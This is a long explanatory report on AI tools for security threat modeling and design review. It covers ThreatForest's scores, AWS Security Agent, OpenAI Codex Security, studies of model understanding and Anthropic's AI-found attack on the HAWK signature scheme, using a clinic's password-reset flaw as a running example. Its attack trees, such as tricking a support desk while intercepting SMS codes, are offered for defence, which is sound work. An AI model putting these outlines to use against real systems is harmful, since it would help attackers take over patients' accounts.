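| Threat statements | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Technique mapping | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Mitigations | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Attack steps per application | 240 | 87 |
| Different techniques per application | 89 | about 29 |
| Average time | 9.2 minutes | 6.9 minutes |
| Average cost | $7.78 | $1.33 |

The single call wrote better threats and mitigations for about a sixth of the price, while ThreatForest produced nearly three times as many attack steps. ThreatForest's trees were also more uniform in depth, with averages of 4.6 to 5.5 levels across the applications, compared with 2.0 to 6.6 for the single call.

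Based on the mapping scores, and assuming one match per step, ThreatForest produces about 70 defensible matches and 170 poor ones per application, while the single call produces about 55 and 32. Because ThreatForest generates more steps, a team would have to check 153 more matches to gain about 15 defensible ones.

This part of the tool should be easy to improve, because the embedding program caused most of the problems. In the chatbot example, the first step was only that the insider had database permissions. The program matched it to a technique for running code on cloud services, apparently because the wording was similar. The single call did better because the language model named the technique directly. Leo and colleagues had chosen embeddings because they were cheaper and more consistent.

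A longer list of steps may not cover more of the real threats. ThreatForest wrote exactly 12 threats for every application, which looks more like a target than a count of the threats each system faced. It produced only nine trees for the chatbot, so at least three threats had no tree. A team with a security expert might prefer the single call and have the expert add what it missed. Breadth is more useful to a team that wants every application reviewed in the same format, provided someone has time to read the results.

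The quality scores are also less certain than they look. Three models from the same family as the generator rated each item, and a fourth model could confirm or lower their scores. The raters mostly agreed. A judge from a different family came within one level of the panel on the five-level scale in 97.6% of cases, but it matched the panel exactly only about half the time and tended to score higher. Human experts were meant to review the results, but the published scores come from the models.

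Besides the general question of how far to trust AI judges, there is the problem that the panel worked from the same system description as ThreatForest. If the scan and interview missed the clinic's letters, the panel would have no basis for marking down a threat list that left them out. The scores measure how relevant, accurate and well built the items seem, given that description. Leo and colleagues did not compare the threats with an expert's list or with known vulnerabilities, so a score of 0.63 doesn't measure the share of real threats that the tool found.

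### Attacks that combine several threats

Building trees in parallel saves time and keeps one failure from stopping the others. But each process receives only one threat, so it cannot use what the others find, as Leo and colleagues acknowledge. If an attacker who takes over one account can both steal data and gain more privileges, ThreatForest models the takeover twice instead of connecting the two consequences.

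The clinic could run into a more serious version of this problem after repairing its password reset. Suppose it now sends a code by text, and the threat list contains two separate entries. In one, an employee of the SMS provider reads patients' messages. In the other, a caller tries to trick the support desk. The first tree ends when the employee learns which specialist a patient sees. The second requires the caller to have the code, which seems hard to get. Together, they make a much easier attack:

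```
Get a new password from the support desk                  AND
|-- Phone the desk and ask for a reset
`-- Read the code as it passes through the SMS provider
```

The process working on the second tree might identify this, since the system description includes the SMS provider. But it has no record that another process has already found someone who can read the messages.

Leo and colleagues suggest comparing attack paths across threats before writing mitigations. This would require more model calls, since twelve threats make 66 pairs and 220 groups of three. A program could narrow these down by looking for a step in one tree that another tree makes possible. It would have to match "read appointment reminders" with "read the reset code", which require the same access but are worded differently.

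A model given all the threats in a single call could combine them, but the panel did not score combined attacks separately. The car study provides some indirect evidence. One of its attacks had two paths that met at the car's internal network. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the step onto that network right in all ten attempts on one path and eight on the other. GPT-5.2 got it right in one attempt on the first path and five on the second.

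## AI design review and threat modeling tools in use

Several companies now offer AI tools for finding security problems in a system's design, and some organisations have built their own. Vendors describe these tools in similar language, but the tools do three different jobs:

| Job | What the tool starts from | What it produces | How people can catch a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a design against written requirements | Design documents and a list of rules | A verdict on each rule | Compare the document with the rule |
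| Producing an open-ended threat model | Design documents, code or both | A system description and a list of threats | Discuss each threat, though missing ones don't show |
| Steering a search for bugs | Code and a threat model | Ranked vulnerabilities, often with fixes | Run the attack |

Writing an open-ended threat model requires the most judgment. For a requirements check, people have already decided what matters, and the tool only has to work out whether the design complies. A bug-finding tool can often try an attack and drop the finding if the attack fails. A tool writing an open-ended threat model has no rule to compare the design with and often nothing to run. It has to determine who might attack, which facts matter and when the list of threats is long enough.

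AWS lists the requirements check and the threat model as separate features of AWS Security Agent, which is now part of a wider service called AWS Continuum. OpenAI's Codex Security searches for bugs.

### Checking a design against written requirements

With AWS's design review, an organisation's security team first writes its requirements in ordinary language. AWS's *Manage security requirements* recommends that each one state when it applies, what counts as compliance and what counts as a violation. The clinic might write this one:

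```
name:              verify-callers-before-reset
applies to:        any procedure in which staff reset a user's password
not applicable if: staff cannot reset passwords
compliant if:      the caller proves control of something that only the
                   user should have, such as the phone on record
non-compliant if:  the caller only has to give facts that other people
                   could know
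```

The team can also switch on ready-made sets of requirements. AWS offers sets based on its own best practices and on outside standards, such as the payment card industry's security rules. Or the team can upload its policies and let the tool turn them into requirements. But uploading new documents replaces every requirement in the set, including any that people wrote by hand. If someone at the clinic uploaded a revised password policy to the same set, the rule above would disappear unless the policy contained it.

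Someone then uploads the design documents. AWS's *Create a design review* sets a limit of five files and 6 MB in total, and says that a review typically takes minutes. According to *Shift Left or Fall Behind*, an article on AWS's community site, the tool gives one of four verdicts on each requirement. For the clinic's rule, the right verdict would depend on what the documents contain:

| Content of the clinic's documents | Right verdict |
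|---|---|
| Staff ask callers for their name and date of birth | Non-compliant |
| Staff send a code to the phone on record and callers read it back | Compliant |
| Staff "verify" callers, with no details | Insufficient data |
| The web application's architecture, with nothing about the phone desk | Insufficient data |

"Insufficient data" is a useful verdict because it comes with a description of the missing information. In the last row, though, nothing in the documents suggests that staff can reset passwords, so a tool could easily return the fourth verdict, "not applicable", and the clinic would see no warning.

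This requirement catches the reset flaw without mentioning appointment letters. But somebody had to realise in advance that callers might know facts about other people, so most of the judgment went into writing the rule. *Shift Left or Fall Behind* acknowledges that design review does not replace threat modeling. It suggests uploading an existing threat model with the design so the tool can check whether the design addresses those threats.

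The verdicts can also change from run to run. In *I ran AWS Security Agent's full pipeline on my personal project* (2026), a developer uploaded four documents about a quiz app, and the first review found no violations. The developer then added two requirements, on log retention and data storage location, and reran the review. The tool correctly flagged violations of both. It also changed its verdict on an existing secret-protection requirement from compliant to non-compliant, although the documents were the same.

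The developer concluded that the first run had missed a problem and recommended several runs for important documents. Two runs aren't enough to tell which verdict was right, but repetition would help if the misses are random. If each run had an independent 50% chance of missing a problem, three runs would all miss it only one time in eight. Repetition would not help with a procedure that the documents leave out.

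### Producing an open-ended threat model

AWS Security Agent can build a threat model from design documents, source code or both. According to AWS's *Create a threat model*, the tool analyses the planned design if given only documents, and what the developers built if given only code. A team can therefore use it on documents before any code exists. If given both, the tool focuses on what the documents cover and uses the code as background. So if the clinic uploaded a design document about online booking along with all its code, the tool might pay little attention to the support console.

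Each run produces a system overview and a list of threats. AWS's *Review threats from a threat model* says the overview can cover the system's purpose, components, trust boundaries, data flows, existing protections and sensitive data. It can also list the security assumptions the tool made. For the clinic, these might include "support staff confirm a caller's identity before resetting a password". A developer might overlook this assumption, but someone who works on the phones could explain how staff confirm identity.

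The tool gives each threat a STRIDE category, a severity level and a recommendation. It also names the attacker, the conditions the attack requires, the attacker's action and its impact, which together come close to an abuse case. Where it can, it links the threat to the code files that support it, which makes the threat easier to check. The clinic's letters would have no code file to link to.

People still decide what to do with the list. They can reword a threat, change its severity, dismiss it or add one the tool missed. AWS advises them to correct the overview by supplying better documents or more code and running the analysis again.

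How AWS Security Agent classified an application's purpose may have affected the result of one user's test. In *Let's try threat modeling with AWS Security Agent*, amarelo_n24 ran the tool on a web application that a generative AI had written for testing security tools. After about an hour, the tool reported no threats, and its overview described the application's defects as something to evaluate rather than fix. The README, a file that introduces the code, had described the application as a site for security testing.

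The user then had the application recreated without any such wording, and this time the tool found threats. This is weak evidence that the wording caused the earlier result, because the user recreated the whole repository instead of changing only the README. The user also calls this explanation speculation. If it is right, an outdated note such as "demo only" could hide threats in a system that real patients use. A reader could still notice the mistake in the overview, but not from the empty threat list alone.

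AWS (2026) says the feature provides "a contextually relevant threat model with actionable mitigations". Neither that announcement nor AWS's instructions for the feature includes figures on how many real threats it finds or how many entries in its threat models are wrong. The feature's design differs from that of ThreatForest, Amazon's research tool, so ThreatForest's test scores can't substitute for those figures.

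### What AWS has released

AWS announced the threat modeling feature as a free public preview on June 17, 2026. AWS's *Document history*, which runs to August, records no move to general availability, the stage at which AWS considers a feature ready for ordinary use. In early December, AWS's main page for Continuum listed neither threat modeling nor design review among its features. But AWS still stated in its late-November FAQ that Continuum performs threat modeling, and the user guide still described both features, so they are probably still available as previews.

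Continuum's feature for code vulnerabilities was released faster, going from selected customers only in June to general availability by early December. AWS has not explained the difference, which may have been a commercial decision or may reflect bugs being easier to confirm.

### Using a threat model to search for bugs

OpenAI launched Codex Security in March 2026, after a private test under the name Aardvark. The tool first analyses a code repository and writes a threat model of what the system does, what it trusts and where it is most exposed. It then searches the code for vulnerabilities, uses the threat model to judge how much harm each could do, and where possible tests them in a sandbox, an isolated copy where an attack can do no damage. Finally, it proposes fixes.

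Users can edit the threat model, which could make a big difference at the clinic. From the code alone, Codex Security might treat the support console as a trusted internal tool and rank problems in it low. Testing the password reset in a sandbox wouldn't help either, since it works as specified. But suppose someone adds this line to the threat model:

```
Patients' dates of birth are not secret. We print them on letters.
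```

The date comparison in the reset code now looks like a weak login check, so the search could report it. The tool would find the flaw in the code, but only because a person had supplied the fact that makes it a flaw.

Codex Security can also revise the threat model when users change the severity of a finding. This should reduce irrelevant reports over time, but it could preserve a mistake, for example if the clinic's developers marked the reset finding as minor because they thought the phone desk was someone else's responsibility.

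OpenAI reports several improvements during the private test:

| Measure | Reported result |
|---|---|
| False positives, all repositories | Down more than 50% |
| Findings with overstated severity | Down more than 90% |
| Irrelevant reports, one repository | Down 84% |
| Critical findings in 30 days | 792, from over 1.2 million code changes |
| High-severity findings in the same 30 days | 10,561 |

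These are OpenAI's own figures, and the first three compare the product with its earlier versions. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so a halved false positive rate could be 30% or 5%, depending on whether it began at 60% or 10%. The 84% comes from a single repository. A tool can also reduce false positives by reporting fewer findings, and OpenAI does not say how many vulnerabilities the product missed. Still, the last two rows work out at about one serious finding per 100 code changes, which a development team could plausibly keep up with.

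By May 2026, OpenAI's product documentation, *Codex Security*, described much the same process, in which the tool scanned connected repositories one code change at a time and validated the most promising findings before showing them to users. The published improvements predate the much stronger models of late 2026, so they are a poor guide to how well the product works now.

### Fifteen published vulnerabilities

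OpenAI's announcement lists 15 examples of serious vulnerabilities that Codex Security found in open-source software. It gives little more than a short name and a reference number for each, so sorting them into implementation bugs and design flaws involves some guesswork.

| Likely type | Examples | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation bug, memory handling | Writing or reading past the end of a buffer, or freeing the same memory twice, all in encryption software | 7 |
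| Implementation bug, other | File paths that lead outside the intended folder; injection into a user directory; division by zero | 3 |
| Design flaw | Sessions that continue unchanged after a password change; verification emails that anyone can trigger | 2 |
| Could be either | Two ways around the login checks in Gogs, a program for hosting code; a database connection that doesn't verify the server | 3 |

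As with the clinic's results page, whether each problem is a design flaw or a coding bug depends on what the developers intended. Someone who has stolen a user's session could stay signed in after the user changes the password. This is a design flaw if nobody decided that a password change should end other sessions. The unverified connection could be a designer's choice or something a programmer left in after testing.

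So at least ten of the 15 are implementation bugs, even though a threat model guided the search. A product can therefore include threat modeling and still mainly find bugs. The other five suggest that the product can also detect missing or broken security rules when there is evidence of them in the code.

The list can't show what share of design flaws Codex Security finds, because OpenAI selected the examples and all of them come from published code. It also doesn't show how much the threat model helped. OpenAI would have to run the same search with and without the threat model to measure that.

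### When a bug search includes design documents

AWS's Continuum also combines threat modeling with work on code vulnerabilities. AWS says the threat models feed into the service's process for finding, ranking, testing and fixing vulnerabilities. *AWS launches Continuum to find and fix code vulnerabilities at machine speed* (Riley, 2026) reports that the service also draws on a customer's documents, communications and business priorities. Continuum builds working attacks in a sandbox to weed out false positives. At first a person stays involved and sees the reasoning for each recommendation, and customers can automate more later.

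Documents can help an AI tool find a flaw in a feature that works as intended. AWS gives the example of an administrators' page that displays a database password. Ordinary code scanners don't flag the page because it works as designed. AWS's penetration testing tool, which attacks a running application to find weaknesses, gets the page's purpose from a requirements document and connects the page with a separate bug. An attacker can use the bug to steal an administrator's session, then open the page and read the password.

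Fixing the bug would block this route, but an attacker who took over an administrator's account in any other way could still get the password. Removing the password from the page would change the design. Unlike the clinic's flaw, this one is entirely inside the software. The vendor provided the example to illustrate what the product can do, so it doesn't show how often the tool succeeds on customers' systems.

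### What organisations report from their own use

Some organisations have built their own tools for design review and threat modeling, and the benefits they describe are mostly speed and reach. AGL, an Australian energy company, has an AI agent for security architecture reviews. iTnews' *AGL builds AI agent for security architecture reviews* (September 2026) sums up the benefit as "Getting to first draft faster". The word "draft" suggests that people still complete the review, and saving time doesn't show that the finished review is any better.

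At the University of New South Wales, the security architect Brendan D'Arcy has presented a system that checks architecture documents against security standards. *Revolutionising Cybersecurity Reviews* describes how a separate AI agent assesses each principle, such as data protection or access control, and the system then generates a formal report in Word. D'Arcy says it saves teams 70% to 90% of their time.

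That is D'Arcy's estimate for his own system, and on a ten-hour review it would leave one to three hours of human work. Whether that is an improvement depends on which work people still do. Reviewers may lose nothing if the saved hours used to go to formatting reports and looking up standards. But the same time saving could cause them to miss problems like the clinic's if they used to spend those hours asking the system's owners how things really work.

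Adobe and the communications company Twilio have built tools for open-ended threat modeling. Adobe's *Scaling your threat modeling program using GenAI* explains that manual threat modeling would have caused significant bottlenecks as the company grew. Twilio had a similar problem, with many teams designing features at once. Twilio's *Beyond the checklist* says its Threat Model Assistant lets teams start threat modeling while they are still designing. Each company is describing its own tool.

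The travel company TUI has scaled AI-assisted threat modeling the furthest, to more than 100 teams. Its system runs on Amazon Bedrock, a service that provides access to AI models. In *Appsec roundup*, Shostack (2026) recommends an account of the system by TUI and Amazon staff, and finds many of the design decisions interesting. He comments on how the system was built but not on the quality of its threat models.

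The count of 100 teams shows that an organisation can use such a tool widely, but it doesn't measure whether the teams' analysis improved. The tool's value depends on what each team did before. Even a list of common threats might prompt a useful discussion in a team that had never analysed its designs. But a team that used to spend an afternoon with a security expert could end up with a longer list and a worse analysis.

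## Whether models lack the context that design reasoning needs

A security expert who spends an afternoon with a team can ask how people really use the system. An AI tool usually works from the files it is given. If it misses the clinic's password reset flaw, the model may have lacked context, because nothing in the files mentioned the letters or the phone desk. Or it may reason poorly about designs, and would have missed the flaw even with all the facts. A team can supply missing context by writing more down or answering questions, but poor reasoning calls for a better model or a person.

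### Four kinds of context

Context means the facts about a system's purpose, users, operation and likely attackers that affect which threats matter. Sorting these facts by where they can be found shows which ones a tool can access.

| Kind of context | Example from the clinic | Where to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Present in code | The console issues a temporary password when the date of birth matches | The source code |
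| Written elsewhere | Appointment letters carry the patient's name and date of birth | A letter template in another office's files |
| Known only to people | Agents read the temporary password out to whoever phoned | The support agents |
| Not yet decided | How many patients the clinic would risk locking out to stop impostors | The clinic's managers, once somebody asks them |

Finding the reset flaw requires combining the first three facts. The third would count as written elsewhere if the clinic had a training script for its phone desk. The flaw also depends on flatmates and former partners seeing each other's post, which a model can infer from general knowledge.

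The clinic hasn't yet decided how much inconvenience it will accept, so no tool can look up the answer. That decision matters later, when the clinic chooses a repair. A model that rates the flaw "medium" and recommends sending a code by text message has guessed what the clinic will decide, and readers may not notice the guess.

### Who has the context in an organisation

Verreydt and colleagues' interviews at seven large Dutch organisations suggest that a lot of context is never written down. One participant said the documentation they get is "almost never up-to-date", and another said there is "no single record, with the truth". Teams therefore spend the start of a session correcting the diagram.

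Developers, the product owner, an architect and someone from the security team usually attend threat modeling sessions. Operations staff seldom do. Two participants thought that people who respond to security incidents would be especially useful, because they know which weaknesses attackers actually exploit, but they rarely have time either. At the clinic, the support agents are the ones who know how a reset works, and they would probably be absent too.

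Participants also said that estimating risk takes both business knowledge and security expertise. One doubted that development teams could estimate risk even with a method, since "they would still be guessing it". Another complained that threat modeling tools make it hard to include business logic.

The interviews took place in 2022 and early 2023, mostly with people who advocated threat modeling inside their organisations, and had little to do with AI tools. But stale diagrams and absent colleagues are organisational problems that a stronger model does not remove.

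### Shostack's doubts

Shostack's scepticism is mostly about reasoning. In *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he doubts that chatbots will produce decent threat models anytime soon. He argues that much of what looks like intuition in an experienced person is pattern recognition, and that a language model may pick up different patterns from text. He suspects that models will be less good at this work as long as they are "language models" rather than "concept models".

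He also worries that readers will trust the output too readily, because language models sound confident and people tend to assume that a confident speaker knows the subject. The output is tedious too, so readers get bored and check it less carefully.

Shostack hedges all of this by admitting that his intuition would not have predicted everything models can already do. He also thinks a model might improve security in a team that would otherwise do no threat modeling or leave it to untrained people.

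In *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling* (2026), Shostack criticises a threat model that a chatbot produced as part of a code repository audit. Its list of "assets at risk" mixes things worth stealing, such as a user database, with ways of attacking and the consequences of attacks. Missing context can't explain that mistake, because telling an asset from an attack requires no knowledge of the organisation. Shostack attributes the mistake to the small amount of training data on threat modeling. A single answer to a single prompt is weak evidence, though, and a prompt that asked the four questions in order might have produced a tidier list.

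### Potemkin understanding

Shostack also cites *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), which examines whether models understand the concepts they can explain. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then wrote lines that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that they didn't.

Their argument starts from why exams work on people. Somebody who wrongly believes that a haiku has 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions expose the mistake. To make this exact, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every possible example valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is *f\**, and *H* is the set of interpretations that people hold in practice. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions *S* that is enough to test a person:

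```
keystone:   if f is in H, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*
potemkin:   f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f differs from f* elsewhere
```

The guarantee in the top line covers only the ways people misunderstand things. A model might misunderstand a concept in some other way and still pass the exam. In threat modeling, a model could define spoofing perfectly and give textbook examples, yet fail to see that callers can easily impersonate patients at a clinic that accepts a date of birth over the phone as proof of identity.

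Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they defined a concept correctly, they still misjudged about 28% of examples, and they failed about 40% of the time when asked to write or edit one.

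The paper gives the first of those figures as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that pure guessing scores 1. The forum post *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* objects that doubling makes the numbers look bigger. It halves all three figures, but the paper describes doubling only for the judging task, so 40% is probably right for the other two.

The post's complaint about the lack of a human comparison group is more serious. Students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and the study doesn't measure how often people make the same errors. The critic still doubts that people would do as badly as the models and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise poorly.

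A further test added two early reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini. Each model produced an example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judged whether the example was valid. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and o3-mini less than 2%. In another test, the models wrote and answered new questions related to ones they had got right, then graded the answers. The grades conflicted with what the model had intended 33% of the time for o3-mini and 23% for GPT-4o. So reasoning reduced the first kind of inconsistency but apparently not the second.

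All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. More recently, *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a related gap between how well models judge items one at a time and how well they list every acceptable item. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and a Claude Opus model each nearly closed the gap on one simple kind of task, but both still had a large gap on code. Reasoning closed the gap where the model could execute a rule to find the answers. Threat elicitation is a listing task with no such rule, so a model might immediately agree that the clinic's reset is unsafe if asked about it, yet still leave it off a list.

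In *CNeo-Bench* (2026), Kimi-K2.5 failed to recover the original form of 28% of the Chinese neologisms it could explain. These failures may be due to poor recall of the exact wording, which makes the result less relevant to whether models lack the context that design reasoning needs.

*Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* found that five leading models of 2025 were good at recalling facts and spotting basic vulnerabilities but considerably worse at evaluating whole systems and designing new ones. People also find evaluation harder than recall, so the lower scores alone do not show that the models have the kind of misunderstanding that Mancoridis and colleagues describe.

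### Six models with the same facts

One way to test reasoning is to give different models identical context. Sager and Hochuli (2025) did this in *Threat Identification and Mitigation using Process Models*, which studied insider threats, where staff misuse their legitimate access, at an office that issues insurance cards. Each model received a diagram of the office's procedure, including steps clerks do by hand, along with answers to questions about the procedure and entries from a database of known insider threats. Sager and Hochuli then counted how many of the threats the models listed were viable, meaning coherent, relevant, not duplicated and with at most one mistake.

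| Model | Threats listed | Viable | Share viable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 23 | 22 | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32 | 17 | 53% |
| DeepSeek, 14 billion parameters | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 15 | 4 | 27% |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 27 | 4 | 15% |

The small models invented steps that were not in the diagram and matched threats to the wrong security principles. Every model had the same material, so missing context cannot explain the difference between them. The claim that models reason poorly looks correct for models of this size, but much weaker for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 and has since surpassed several times.

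The table shows only whether the listed threats made sense. Two security consultants who reviewed the Claude Opus 4 results also looked for omissions, and their comments point to both explanations. One said malicious changes to the code were implausible because caseworkers don't usually have access to it. The model could have avoided that mistake if someone had told it who had access.

The same consultant noticed that the model had missed identity theft in the step where clerks process returned letters. For that step, it listed unauthorised access to data and a buffer overflow, which is a memory-handling bug. The step was in the diagram, and the model had the information that a clerk was handling other people's post, but it still proposed a programming error. Missing context was therefore probably not the main problem in this case, which is the closest in any of these studies to the clinic's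 letters.

### Reading the repository and asking the team

People who expect AI to overcome the lack of context usually point to agents that read whole repositories. *Humans in the Loop Can Improve Automated Threat Modeling for ML-Enabled Systems* describes a summer research project at Carnegie Mellon University whose author came to share this view. The project began with the finding that models given a short system description often invent the missing details and write a plausible threat model of a system that doesn't exist.

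To solve this problem, the researcher had one model question the developer while another decided when there was enough information. The system then listed likely attackers, entry points, assets and assumptions, which a person checked. It also searched for chains of threats that cross several components. The researcher tested it in 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro on one sample application.

| Set-up | Precision | Recall |
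|---|---|---|
| STRIDE GPT | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Questions and answers only | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Model-written context only | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Both of these | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Full system, with human checks | 0.46 | 0.86 |

These recall figures are all multiples of one seventh, so the reference list probably contained only seven general threats. If so, the model found one of them with the questions and answers alone, and the full system found six. The answers helped little until the model had also organised what it knew about attackers and assets. But the full system added human checks and the search for chains at the same time, so the experiment can't show which doubled the recall.

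The researcher never submitted the work for publication, partly because the sample was small and partly because they believed better models would make the system unnecessary. A coding agent told to threat model a repository can answer many of its own questions by reading the code. The researcher suspects that such an agent would now match or beat the original system, but hasn't tested this.

This reply is convincing for context that is in the code or in documents stored alongside it. AWS's Continuum already draws on a customer's documents and communications, and an agent that searched the clinic's email might find a complaint about a letter that went to the wrong house. But the clinic's repository doesn't contain the letter template or the phone procedure.

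A tool can fill that gap by asking people, and ThreatForest also interviews its user before listing threats. But the tool has to ask the right question of someone who knows the answer, and the clinic's developers don't know about the letters. It would also have to ask them who else to talk to.

Human reviewers also lack context at first. Verreydt and colleagues describe a facilitator from the security team as a usual member of a threat modeling session, and that facilitator may never have seen the system before. One organisation hired an outside expert to introduce threat modeling, and a participant saw an advantage in the expert not sharing the organisation's biases. An outsider might ask why the clinic prints dates of birth on its letters, which the staff stopped noticing years ago.

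It is fairer to compare a model that has only files to a consultant on the first morning than to an employee of ten years. But by the afternoon, the consultant may have sat next to a support agent and heard them handle a reset. A model learns about that only if someone thinks to record it or answers a question about it.

### The HAWK attack

Context was missing in the clinic example, but all of it was available in a case Anthropic published in July 2026. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. These signatures prove who sent a message and that nobody has changed it. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The weakness was in the mathematics itself, so it was a design flaw.

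HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Its designers start with a highly structured grid and disguise it, roughly as if by turning it to an unfamiliar angle. Anyone can see the disguised grid, but only the owner of the secret key knows how it relates to the original. An attacker can try to work out that relationship in order to forge signatures.

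The attack uses a symmetry, a way of moving the grid so that it lands exactly on itself. Turning a sheet of squared paper by 90 degrees is a simple example. The steps are as follows:

1. In 2025, van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, proved that an attacker who knew a suitable symmetry of HAWK's underlying grid could reduce the problem to one of at most half the size. They did not have such a symmetry and concluded that HAWK's security was unaffected.
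2. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found one. It comes from reversing the sign of a particular number in the number system on which HAWK is built.
3. An attacker still has to find the symmetry in its disguised form. This means searching for the shortest step between points in another grid, which anyone can construct from public information.
4. Once the attacker has the symmetry, the method from 2025 recovers the secret key.

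The search in the third step is still enormous for full-size keys, but much smaller than in earlier attacks. In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis (2026) report that breaking HAWK-512 takes 2^108 basic operations instead of 2^150, about four trillion times fewer, and that breaking HAWK-1024 takes 2^182 instead of 2^288. Anthropic describes this as halving the effective key size, because users would have to double their keys to restore the old level of security. HAWK's selling point was efficiency, so larger keys would remove most of the reason to choose it. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on July 29, a day after publication.

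Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Several copies of the model read the published research and ran experiments. One copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another later found a way to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed it worked.

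HAWK's designers were impressed by the attack but less surprised than one might expect after two years of review. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Van Gent thought only one modest step had been missing, and a person reached similar results later that week. The cryptographer Matthew Green similarly writes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack extends well-known tools and needs no fundamentally new mathematics.

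Even so, experts had the same tools and hadn't completed the attack. The HAWK result makes it hard to argue that language models can only find bugs in code, or that they can't reason about a design when they have the facts. It doesn't show that they would reason equally well about support agents and flatmates, which is a different sort of problem.

Context explains part of the difference. Everything the model needed to know about HAWK was public and written down, in the specification and in papers on earlier attacks. The model did not need to know what staff do when a customer phones, or to decide whether recovering a secret key counts as harm. Van Gent and Pulles had already identified what to look for, and Ducas considers finding the right direction harder than taking the final step. The clinic had no comparable paper suggesting that an attacker might want a patient's date of birth.

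The other difference is that a computer could check the result. The researchers could pick a secret key, run the attack against HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, and see a few hours later whether it had recovered the key. A model with a test like this can try many ideas and discard the failures.

Anthropic saw how much this matters when the same model improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method. The attack would take far too much computation to run. The model devised it in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. They could at least check the mathematics, but someone would have to visit the clinic to confirm its flaw.

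### An experiment that would separate the two claims

To learn whether models lack context or reason poorly, researchers could keep the model and the system fixed and change only the context. They would start with the clinic's code and add each other kind in turn:

| Material given to the model | What a failure to find the reset flaw would suggest |
|---|---|
| Code only | Nothing about reasoning, since the code doesn't mention the letters or the phone call |
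| Code and the clinic's documents, including a sample letter | Little, if the phone procedure is not in the documents |
| Code, documents and notes from interviews with staff | Either poor reasoning or trouble finding two facts in a large pile of text |
| One page that states the relevant facts together | Poor reasoning |

If the model failed with the documents but succeeded once it had the interview notes, missing context would be the better explanation for the failure. If it succeeded only with the single page, it could connect the facts but not pick them out of the documents, and adding more documents might worsen its results.

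The researchers need to measure separately how the model uses information about decisions the clinic has not yet made, because this information should not affect whether the model finds the flaw. They could tell the model that managers will accept no more than a few locked-out patients a month and see whether its recommended repair changes. Without that information, the model should point out that the clinic still has to decide how many lockouts it will accept.

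The order in which information is added could make the results misleading. The flaw depends on both the letters and the phone calls, so adding either fact alone might not help the model find it, and whichever came last would get all the credit. Testing every combination of documents, interview notes and management decisions on top of the code would avoid this, and needs only eight versions. Some runs should also include irrelevant documents of the same length, since more text can distract a model. In the test by Adamov and colleagues, the larger batch of documentation gave slightly lower coverage than the smaller one.

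Each existing study covers part of this. Adamov and colleagues varied the documents but had no staff to interview. Sager and Hochuli kept the context fixed and varied the model. The Carnegie Mellon project added a developer's answers but also changed the procedure. A human team should also get the same eight packs, because a flaw that experienced people miss even with all the facts would be a poor test of a model.

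In another version, the researchers would leave the letters and the phone procedure out of the files and let the model question people playing the clinic's staff. The developers would know nothing about the letters, and staff in the office that sends them would mention dates of birth only if asked. A model could do well with every written pack and still fail this version because it never asked to speak to that office.

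## Checking a threat model that an AI has written

Once an AI tool has produced a threat model for the clinic, someone has to decide whether the clinic can act on it. This is Shostack's fourth question, "Did we do a good job?", asked about work that nobody at the clinic did. A reviewer can go about it in this order:

1. Check the system description. If it is wrong or incomplete, correct it and run the analysis again.
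2. Check that each threat is true of this system, relevant to the clinic and specific enough to act on. Delete or rewrite the ones that fail.
3. Look for missing threats, using sources other than the AI's list.
4. Accept the threat model if step 3 turns up nothing serious that the AI could have found from its description. Otherwise, treat it as a draft and have a person repeat the analysis.

The description comes first because one mistake in it can affect many threats, and editing the threat list afterwards fixes only those the reviewer notices.

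A program can check that each component appears in the deployment files, but a person has to supply what the drawing leaves out. Sion, Yskout and colleagues (2020), in *Security threat modeling*, identify four things that data flow diagrams represent poorly. Each suggests a question for the clinic:

| Poorly represented | Question for the clinic |
|---|---|
| Security concepts | How does the support console check who is signing in? |
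| Data | Which details about a patient does a reminder contain? |
| Levels of abstraction | Does the box marked "web application" include the results page? |
| Deployment | Do the web application and the records database run on the same machine? |

The reviewer should also ask what staff do by hand, since a diagram that follows the usual rules omits the phone call.

### Judging each threat

A threat is true if the attack could work against the system as it stands, meaning the components exist and nothing already blocks the attack. It is relevant if it would harm someone the clinic is responsible for and the clinic could do something about it. It is specific if an engineer could tell from the entry what to change.

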